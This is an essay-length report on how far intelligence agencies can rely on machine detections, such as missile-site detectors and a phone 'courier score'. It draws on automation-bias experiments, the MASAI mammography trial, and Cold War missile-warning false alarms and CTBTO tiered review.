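The courier score is harder to classify than the attendance figures. Phone records reflect what people do. If the score is high because of trips the man made to deliver messages, his conduct helped cause it, and it would have been lower if he had stayed at home. If it is high because of his district or his relatives' calls, an innocent man in the same flat would have scored about the same. Nobody can tell from the number alone which of these explains it. An explanation could therefore matter even if it did not make the model more accurate, because it could show whether the score is evidence about this man or about people like him.

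An explanation isn't enough, however. The rule "Detain every man under thirty in this district" is completely transparent but fails both Thomson's test and the sensitivity test. An opaque face match could pass both if the program picked the man out because the camera had recorded him at the scene.

Other philosophers, including Sarah Moss and Rima Basu, argue that moral stakes affect what people are justified in believing as well as what they should do. On this view, called *moral encroachment*, evidence strong enough to justify believing that a vehicle is a launcher might not justify believing that a named man is a courier, because the belief itself could wrong him. An analyst might then be justified in writing that the man is probably a courier, but not that he is one.

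Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that only evidence should determine what people believe, while moral concerns should affect how carefully they investigate and what they do afterwards. Moral encroachment is also difficult to apply when the stakes are high on both sides. If missing a courier could lead to a bombing, defenders of moral encroachment have to explain why only the possible wrong to the suspect raises the standard for belief. The dispute matters less to an agency than to a philosopher, because either side can ask for more investigation before anyone detains the suspect.

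### Opaque witnesses

A strong argument against requiring understanding is that courts already rely on opaque sources. A witness usually can't say how she recognised a face, and an experienced radiologist may be unable to say why a shadow on a scan looks wrong. A court that accepts a witness who is right 80 percent of the time but rejects statistical evidence that is right 99 percent of the time will also make more mistakes than necessary.

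This reply rebuts the claim that evidence must be transparent, but not the claim that it must depend on what this person did. A lawyer can ask the witness how far away she was and whether it was dark, and she would probably have given a different account if the man hadn't been there. An agency can similarly record the conditions in which a model fails and change the input to see which facts the score depends on, although changing the input won't show whether those facts distinguish couriers from delivery drivers.

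The gatecrasher arguments are also weaker when an action implies no blame. Health officials quarantine people who have probably been exposed to a dangerous infection, without accusing them of anything. Watching the phone's user is arguably closer to quarantine, while detaining him as a member of an armed group is closer to a verdict.

Higher stakes therefore require more understanding, though not always an explanation of the output. Tested error rates are enough to justify taking another image of a shed. Before collecting more data on a man's phone, an agency should also know when the model fails. To use the score in a judgment about him, it needs independent evidence that the pattern distinguishes couriers from other people, and some idea of which facts already went into the score. To detain him, it needs evidence of his own conduct that someone can assess without the model. If the agency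 can't get that evidence, the gatecrasher arguments imply that it should leave him free even at a well-tested probability of 99 percent, although nearly everyone it left free at that probability would be a courier.

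## Experiments on cues, deadlines and explanations

How far an agency can rely on a detection depends partly on what its analysts do with the machine's output. The anchoring calculation, for example, assumed that an analyst who has seen the model's label accepts five times as many false launchers as one who hasn't. Researchers have measured such effects for decades, but mostly in students, radiologists and members of the public. Very few have tested working intelligence analysts.

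### Searching southeast China for missile sites

The experiment closest to the launcher case dates from 2017, when object detectors were much weaker than they are now. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) searched a stretch of the Chinese coast about the size of Portugal, using a neural network trained on 94 missile sites elsewhere in China. Software then grouped the network's detections into about 2,100 candidate locations, in an area that contained 16 real sites.

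Three students searched all of it by eye. Each had spent 500 to 900 hours analysing satellite images, but had never looked for missile sites. Six other people saw only the candidates, one at a time, and pressed a key to accept or reject each one. Four were novices and two had at least 1,000 hours of experience.

| Group | Average time | Real sites found, out of 16 | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
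| Three students searching by eye | 60 hours | 15, 12 and 14 | 0, 2 and 0 |
| Four novices checking candidates | 42 minutes | 15, 15, 11 and 14 | 1, 1, 1 and 0 |
| Two experienced people checking candidates | 43 minutes | 15 and 15 | 0 and 0 |

Marcum and colleagues calculate that, over the same area, the novices were 81 times faster than the students and almost exactly as accurate. The computers needed about 13 hours to process the images, but they ran unattended. The novices spent little more than a second on each candidate. Together they had more than 8,000 opportunities to accept a false candidate and did so only three times.

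But all six people who used the candidate list missed the same site, because it wasn't on the list. The network had detected the site with 99.999 percent confidence, but a later step in the software discarded it as a probable error because there were no other detections nearby. All three students who searched by eye found it. An agency with only the list would have had no sign that a site was missing.

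The experiment was small, and the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random. One of the two experienced reviewers was an author of the paper and had prepared the briefing on what missile sites look like. Still, the students who searched by eye had more experience than the novices, so experience can't explain why the novices did as well in so much less time.

Some kind of filter, like the step that lost the site, is unavoidable because even an accurate detector makes many errors over a large area. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, estimate that a detector with 99 percent accuracy would make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres. They searched the same stretch of coast again with a newer network, which produced 354 candidates, including all 16 sites. They then trained other networks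 to look around each candidate for the parts of a missile site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. Combining these results cut the list to 55 candidates, still including all 16 sites. A stricter combination cut it to 26 but lost one real site.

Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations and reported the best results for these 16 sites, so the method would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere. They didn't test human reviewers. About 29 percent of the candidates on the list of 55 are real, compared with less than 1 percent on the original list. A reviewer could spend a minute on each of the 55 and finish within the hour, but she would also have much more reason to believe the machine.

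### What searchers overlook

A cue that points to one object can make people miss another. In a 1999 study by Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, soldiers wearing see-through helmet displays searched a simulated landscape for hidden targets, some of which the display pointed out. The cues helped them find the targets they expected. But when a nuclear device, the most important target, appeared without a cue, soldiers were more likely to miss it if the display was pointing at something else. This effect was smaller when the cues appeared on a hand-held screen instead of over the scene.

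In 2012 Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe used eye tracking to investigate why this happens. Their 47 untrained participants looked for a target hidden in visual noise. For some of them, a simulated detection system marked 75 percent of the targets and 10 percent of the distracting objects. These participants did better overall than those without the marks, but they missed more of the unmarked targets and their eyes covered less of the image. In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify an object rather than show them where to look. These marks brought no benefit, but people did not miss significantly more unmarked targets.

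Suppose the imagery analyst opens the image to check the flagged shed, and a second launcher stands under trees at the other edge of the frame. She may be less likely to notice it than if she had opened the image with no cue. Even a correct cue can therefore weaken a later statement that there were no other launchers in the area.

Rare targets are hard to find even without a misleading cue. Wolfe and two colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for an object missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained a target, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. That may help explain why one of Marcum's novices rejected four real sites that did appear on the list. The novice had to reject well over a hundred false candidates for every real one. Marcum and colleagues also warn that rapid reviewing encourages repetitive keystrokes.

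Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied how a model's errors affect people who search images for nuclear safeguards, the inspections that verify that countries use nuclear material peacefully. They found that some kinds of error harmed human performance much more than others, and that the amount of harm also depended on the model's overall accuracy. A single accuracy figure therefore gives an agency only a rough idea of how a model will affect its analysts. The agency also needs to know which mistakes the model makes and whether people catch them.

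### When a cue becomes an answer

Radiologists in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues often treated the machine's output as the answer, whereas Marcum's reviewers had treated it as a place to look. The 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

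Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the most experienced 46 percent. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, so the 46 percent figure is uncertain.

People in both experiments could examine the images for themselves, but two differences probably explain much of the contrast in results. First, a missile site has a recognisable layout of launch pads and roads, while rating a mammogram takes judgment, and only a biopsy or the passage of time settles whether there is a cancer. This difference is one of degree, since a decoy launcher or a blurred image would make the imagery analyst's task more like the radiologist's. Second, Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct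 suggestions in a row, whereas Marcum's reviewers learned within minutes that nearly every candidate was wrong.

This second difference creates a problem for agencies, because a better model may make its reviewer less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If this applies to missile sites, which nobody has tested, reviewers of Cannaday's list of 55 would accept a larger share of its false candidates than the novices accepted from the list of 2,100.

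*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The participants were 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

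When the advice came from AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time. People with a moderate background in AI did so 25 percent of the time, and those with the most did so 16 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people trust AI too much when they know a little about it. If they are right, a half-day course for analysts could do more harm than good. But they did not vary people's knowledge experimentally, so the pattern may reflect other differences between the groups.

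Changing an answer isn't always a mistake either. In the untimed practice rounds, people got about 53 percent right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, even if it may be wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could have checked it against the picture, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI and scores in the practice rounds, where the cadets had done much better.

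Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, the public's experience of AI changed a great deal in that time, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of all trials, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. That figure is hard to use because it counts everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was right, which appears to include people who had already agreed with the advice.

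Unlike the comparison group, the cadets responded to how the researchers described the source. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that it had had "extensive testing and training" as when told that it was still being tested. An agency would want its analysts to trust a well-tested source more, but in this experiment the advice was as likely to be wrong under either description. If an agency labels the output of its courier model "extensively tested", readers may well give the score more weight without asking whether the model was tested in a similar city.

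### Working against the clock

Three studies have directly examined how having less time affects people who use automated advice: Rice and Keller (2009), two laboratory experiments by Rieger and Manzey (2022), and an online study by Swaroop and colleagues (2024). Their results seem to conflict.

| Study | Task | What happened with less time |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and Keller | Detect targets with an automated aid | People relied on the aid more |
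| Rieger and Manzey, first experiment | Screen luggage X-rays in 4.5 or 9 seconds, with advice before inspecting the image | People did worse, with or without the aid |
| Rieger and Manzey, second experiment | The same, with advice after inspecting the image | People did worse without the aid, but not with it |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Solve logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help | The most useful kind of help changed, and depended on how readily a person followed the AI |

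The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Rice and Keller's main result is about how much people rely on an aid, while Rieger and Manzey's is about how often people are right. Relying more on an aid raises a hurried person's accuracy if the aid is more accurate than that person would be alone, and lowers it if the aid is less accurate. A hurried analyst might therefore do better by deferring to a good launcher-detection model in familiar terrain, but do badly by deferring to it in snow.

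The timing of the advice also matters. In Rieger and Manzey's second experiment, people had already looked at the luggage when the advice arrived, so they had something to compare it with. When the advice came first, it did not protect them from the effects of the shorter deadline. Swaroop and colleagues add that some people follow the AI almost regardless of what it suggests. A kind of help that saves these people time may be of little use to a more sceptical colleague, so an average over both groups can hide the effect on each.

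Rieger and Manzey found that people working with an automated aid usually did worse than the aid would have done alone. If the same were true of imagery analysts, requiring a person to confirm every launcher would make reports less accurate, at least under similar deadlines. Marcum's results support human review, because without it his system would have produced over 2,000 false sites. Human review adds most when the machine raises many false alarms that a person can quickly recognise, and much less when the machine is already more accurate than the reviewer.

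Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both shorter deadlines and more heavily obscured aircraft, so the deadline's share of the difference is unknown. Pressure can also make people reject correct advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner, but the crew overrode it.

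All these experiments used deadlines of seconds or minutes on tasks that people could finish in one sitting. But an analyst with ten minutes to deal with the courier score couldn't check it properly even in ten hours, because the evidence she needs would have to come from a surveillance team. A short deadline makes the imagery analyst somewhat less accurate, but it may leave the phone analyst with no independent evidence at all.

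### Explanations

Explanations often make people agree with a machine more, whether or not it is right, even though they are meant to help people reject bad outputs. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but did make participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

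In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure, sometimes with AI predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models, and heat maps on the chest X-rays should have revealed the bias. Clinicians made the right diagnosis 73 percent of the time without AI. The biased models reduced this by about 11 percentage points when clinicians saw only the predictions, and by about 9 points when they also saw the heat maps. The difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance. This fits Rudin's complaint that a heat map shows which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them.

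Explanations can help when they make checking easier. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, in which an AI system suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided but the explanation made it easy to see whether the suggested route hit a wall. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people tended not to check it. Kahn and colleagues similarly think, based on research on automation bias, that the best designs encourage people to verify an output independently, and that an explanation that is too simple or too demanding may increase misplaced trust.

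Cannaday's component detectors could provide this kind of explanation, although the researchers built them to shorten the list. If the system marked four launch pads and two missiles at a candidate site, a reviewer could check each mark. The phone analyst could also confirm from the records that the phone comes on only near border crossings, but that wouldn't show that its user is a courier. Having confirmed the explanation, he might easily think he had confirmed the conclusion too.

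### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another remedy is to ask people for their own judgment before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared this with other ways of making people think, such as delaying the AI's answer. As a group, these measures reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

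In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional view before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a view first seems to have anchored them to it.

That drawback may still be acceptable when a report needs an independent check. The second look at the launcher was valuable because it was independent, and an analyst who sticks stubbornly to her own reading still provides an independent reading. An agency that only wants the most accurate answer from the analyst and model together has less reason to insist on this order.

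Judging first can't fully protect an analyst who works from cues, because she already knows from the cue where to look. An agency could still withhold the label and score, and mix the flagged images with unflagged ones, including some known to contain launchers. She would then have a reason to search every image in full, and her manager could measure how many launchers she misses. Judging first offers little to the phone analyst, who can't form a view from thousands of call records before he sees the score.

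*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study carried out in real screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't influence their initial readings. The AI acted as a third reader, and if its score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had noticed anything. This arrangement did better than ordinary reading by two radiologists.

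### How far the participants resemble analysts

Students and online volunteers are reasonable stand-ins for analysts in studies of basic attention, because a mark on a screen draws the attention of soldiers, students and radiologists alike. Sandia's researchers found that experts searching for cooling towers behaved much like people doing a standard psychology task with simple shapes. Novices did considerably worse with the cooling towers, and on the hardest images they relied on the model more than the experts did. So students may be a better guide to expert analysts when they do a task they can manage than when they struggle with satellite images.

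Volunteers are much poorer stand-ins for analysts when the question is whether someone will resist a wrong suggestion. Experience more than doubled the success rate of Dratsch's radiologists, and the West Point cadets did better than members of the public. The volunteers also had nothing to lose. An analyst who signs an assessment may have to defend it to a manager or a minister. That could make her more careful, or more reluctant to contradict an expensive system that her agency has told her to use.

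Of these groups, radiologists are the most similar to imagery analysts, because they are trained to look for rare things in images and other people's safety depends on what they find. But Dratsch's radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30 percent of the main set of mammograms, far more than a good system would produce in routine use. Such an experiment shows what people do when the machine is wrong, but not how much harm that causes in a normal week. It may be a better guide to a crisis, or to an enemy who has learned how to deceive the model. None of these groups is a good stand-in for the phone analyst, because in nearly all the tasks participants could at least try to work out the answer themselves.

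### The MASAI trial

Testing whether tiers work in routine use requires running them for months and comparing the results with normal practice. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial did this with more than 100,000 women in Sweden's national screening programme. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* explains that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists. The MASAI researchers randomly assigned women to either standard reading by two radiologists or a tiered system.

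In the tiered system, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could see the software's findings as they worked. The score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but the software didn't diagnose anyone.

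*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the trial's interim results for the first 80,033 women. The tiered system found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports the later analysis of the whole trial, in which the tiered system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do.

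A screening system can find more cancers without being better, because some of them might never have caused harm. The most recent results therefore concern interval cancers, which are found between screening appointments and include cancers that the radiologists missed. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with the tiered system. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to show that the tiered system was not appreciably worse, and it met that test. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 6.7 percentage points higher with the tiered system, a statistically significant difference. About 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups correctly received the all-clear.

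MASAI is the best evidence that a machine score can safely decide where human attention goes. It also suggests that Dratsch's findings overstate the risk from a well-tested system used in familiar conditions. Radiologists in MASAI also saw the software's findings, some of which must have been wrong, yet false alarms did not rise noticeably. Such a system gives people far fewer wrong results to follow than Dratsch gave his participants.

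MASAI tested only one tier, however, and with more human review than intelligence work may include. A radiologist still read scans with a score of 1, but an image of the border with no flagged launchers may have no human reader at all, like the site that disappeared from Marcum's list. The trial also provides no evidence on whether a score should count towards a diagnosis without a radiologist's reading, which would be the medical equivalent of putting the courier score in a finished assessment.

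A software update can also move the line between the tiers. The study of software versions used Norwegian mammograms to compare the version in MASAI with its successor. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. Both gave it to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. The update would therefore have changed who received a second reader without flagging more of the cancers that radiologists tend to miss. An agency that updates its launcher model could likewise move its own tiers without noticing.

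The comparison calls for caution mainly because doctors usually find out whether their judgments were right, while agencies often don't. Most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, so the MASAI researchers could count the misses in both groups. Without similar data on outcomes, an agency couldn't run a trial like MASAI, however many detections it had.

The women in the trial also came from a stable population, in which roughly the same share has cancer each year and tumours look much as they did when engineers trained the software. Dozens of launchers can arrive at a border overnight, which changes the base rate, and their crews try to avoid detection. If one kind of netting hides a launcher from the model, its crew will keep using it, and other crews may copy them. A detection rate measured in spring could be badly out of date by autumn.

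## Tiered alerts in missile warning and nuclear test monitoring

MASAI tested a single tier. Two other systems, whose work is closer to intelligence, have separated automatic detection from confirmed judgment for decades. The US missile warning system looks for attacks, and its operators have minutes to decide whether one is under way. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), an international body in Vienna, looks for secret nuclear explosions and has days to decide whether one has occurred.

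Detections from the older parts of both systems can mostly be explained. An engineer can usually work out which heat source triggered a satellite's sensor, or which seismic stations contributed to a detection. The two systems are therefore good evidence about whether tiered alerts hold up in practice, but only indirect evidence about detections that no one can explain.

### Three levels of conference

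*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes a network with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because the two relied on different physical effects, something that caused a false detection in one was unlikely to cause one in the other.

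The results went to four command posts, including NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, which assessed warnings; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers; and the national command centre at the Pentagon. If a signal was ambiguous, duty officers held a *missile display conference* to compare what they could see. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president.

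| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The duty officers held about seven conferences a day. About two a week concerned a possible threat, and none of these turned out to be an attack. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so false indications were unavoidable. The lowest tier let duty officers handle nearly all of them without involving anyone senior.

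GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that the alarm stayed below that level, so the senators' count is probably right.

One of the four threat assessment conferences followed a correct detection. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). Officers still had to judge whether the launch was an attack.

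### One radar out of three

William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes a call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the procedure, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started another call to bring in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but decided against it, because no second radar had confirmed the missile and the predicted time of impact was passing.

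Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. The phrase literally meant that the equipment was working, but a listener could easily take it to mean that a missile was coming, much as a minister might misread a model's confidence score.

Two days later the cause was still unknown. Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, noted that the software should have been able to distinguish a falling space object from a missile. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the report to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. So a radar that engineers understood well had produced a detection that went unexplained for a time. The duty officer could manage without the explanation because there were two other radars to consult. But it is worrying that the tier worked partly because the officer did not follow the escalation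 rule.

### A test attack on a live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays the explanation that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote for President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way and looked real enough that NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise it as false, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some of the sensor data directly, had noticed the contradiction. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes.

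Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president or the defence secretary aboard. Brown acknowledged mistakes and promised clearer procedures for launching these aircraft.

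Accounts of that morning conflict. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes, not six, to conclude that there was no attack. A later National Security Archive headline states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which both other accounts contradict. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved.

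Investigators never found out exactly what went wrong. After four months of work, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce the failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Yet officers had rejected the warning within minutes, without needing to know why the display showed an attack.

### Random twos

NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. At 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. The count soon jumped to 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter. In less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's display later showed 2,020 missiles, and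 the Pentagon's showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers quickly stopped believing the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and command posts were seeing different numbers. Checking for a logical pattern would not have helped in November, because the test scenario simulated a coherent attack. A detection model's false alarms are likely to be more like the test scenario than the random twos, since a model flags things that resemble real targets. In both incidents, the officers' most reliable check was data that had not passed through the faulty part of the system.

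The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make clear to everyone that there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered precautions, so Pacific Command began preparing its airborne command post for takeoff. The plane took off even though NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The national command plane had also taxied into position, but a senior Pentagon officer stopped it there because the missiles had disappeared from the display, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

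Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause. Software that engineers had added to catch the error did not stop it. SAC crews started their engines again, but this time a missile display conference was enough to resolve the alarm.

Robert Gates, later CIA director, recounted a story he had heard from Brzezinski. Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning and reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive links this second-hand recollection to November 1979, but the hour and the numbers fit June 1980 at least as well.

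Observers still disagree about how dangerous these incidents were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data. GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have been jumpier if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. His objection is serious because officers who rejected a surprise attack in a fairly quiet week might have believed the same display during a confrontation.

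The officers had dealt well with false data, but there was some confusion afterwards, and Senators Hart and Goldwater wondered whether they could have handled a real attack that followed a false alarm. Brown also feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a genuine warning.

### Five missiles in 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system indicated an American missile launch, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, reported a false alarm to his superiors. The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

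General Yury Votintsev, a retired commander of Soviet missile defences, made the incident public in the 1990s, so the alarm does not depend only on Petrov's word, but his reasons are known only from his own account. Petrov told interviewers that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that he had a gut feeling. Soviet ground radars detected no missiles, but they could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack in the first few minutes.

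Petrov's argument about the number of missiles would have failed against the November 1979 display, which showed the kind of attack that officers expected. It is also unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as genuine. He may well have prevented a disaster, but one officer's recollection of a good guess is weak evidence that people can reliably override a machine when they have no second source.

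### From an automatic list to a reviewed bulletin

The CTBTO's stations detect vibrations in the ground and very low-pitched sound in the air (infrasound), among other signals. They send their data to the International Data Centre, where software marks possible signals at each station and looks for groups that could have come from one event. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) describes three stages of automatic processing, which allow the centre to add late data from its primary stations, recordings requested from auxiliary stations, and infrasound data.

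The request to an auxiliary station is a form of cueing. The software has detected a possible event and requests recordings from a particular time to test it. If the event turns out to be noise, the centre has wasted some computing and communication but harmed nobody.

The last automatic list, called Standard Event List 3, contains only hypotheses. To produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin, analysts then examine the signals, discard false events, correct others and add events the software missed. The automatic lists take hours and the bulletin takes days. Even then the CTBTO does not declare that a country has tested a weapon, because the treaty leaves that judgment to its member states.

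The analysts' corrections are also a measure of how well the software works. The share of automatic events they discard shows how often it raises false alarms, and the events they add show how often it misses real ones. Agencies searching for launchers would benefit from keeping both figures. The second figure is useful only if analysts search some of the data themselves, and it leaves out anything that both they and the software miss.

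The centre has too few analysts to examine everything, so it uses minimum criteria for an event to control how many hypotheses the software creates.

### What NET-VISA changed

For years the centre grouped signals with software called Global Association, which relied on rules of thumb. NET-VISA replaces these rules with a probability model. Given the detections *D* at all the stations, it looks for the set of events *E* that makes

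P(*E*) × P(*D* | *E*)

as large as possible. The first term is how likely those events were before anyone looked at the data. The second is how likely the stations would have been to produce these detections if the events had happened, allowing for noise and missed signals.

This makes a station's silence count as evidence. Suppose a station would detect a certain kind of explosion 90 percent of the time and would report a similar signal by chance 1 percent of the time. If it reports nothing, the odds that the explosion happened fall to about a tenth of what they were. The officers reasoned the same way in November 1979 when they saw that the satellites had reported nothing.

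*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60 percent fewer events than Global Association and located events more accurately. By 2017 the UN had proposed NET-VISA as the new production system. The model starts with an estimate of where events usually happen, so it may be less likely to detect an explosion in a place with few earthquakes, unless it allows for events anywhere.

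The 2017 paper also presents a newer model that works directly with the recorded waveforms. NET-VISA uses only the signals that passed a threshold at each station, so it can't use fainter ones. The newer model can combine evidence from the full recordings and recognise an event by its resemblance to an earlier one from the same place.

Waveform cross-correlation also compares new recordings with old ones. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* describes using it to recover small earthquakes and judging the automatic results against the official bulletin. The claim that those small earthquakes predicted the large one is separate and much more ambitious. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) reports that researchers testing the method for the centre still had to review every event manually under its rules.

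Better software has so far not removed the need for review. An analyst could use even a neural network's detections in the same way, by opening the recordings and looking for the signals. That would become harder if a model found events in recordings where an analyst could see only noise, and such detections would start to resemble the courier score.

### What kept the tiers apart

| Feature | Missile warning | Nuclear test monitoring |
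|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes | Hours for automatic lists, days for the bulletin |
| Separate staff | NORAD assesses the warning and other commands respond | Analysts review events and governments judge them |
| Separate data | Satellites and radars | Auxiliary stations and other kinds of sensor |
| Recorded change of status | A named conference for each level | An event enters the Reviewed Event Bulletin |
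| Cost of waiting | Possibly the loss of bombers and command posts | Usually low |

Separate data mattered most in the American false alarms. Laboratory experiments show that short deadlines can make people less accurate, but American officers rejected two false attacks within minutes. They could do this because they already had sensor readings in front of them, which the phone analyst does not have at hand.

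It probably also helped that different staff assessed the warning and acted to save the bombers. An officer responsible for saving bombers has a strong reason to act early, while one who only assesses the warning can wait for the radar. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the two jobs separate, though they admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

With named levels, everyone knew how seriously to take a warning, but people could also react to the level instead of the evidence. On 3 June, the crew of Pacific Command's plane responded to the level of the conference while officers in it were discussing the evidence. An agency could make the same mistake if moving a courier score to a higher review automatically started more surveillance.

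### Acting before confirmation

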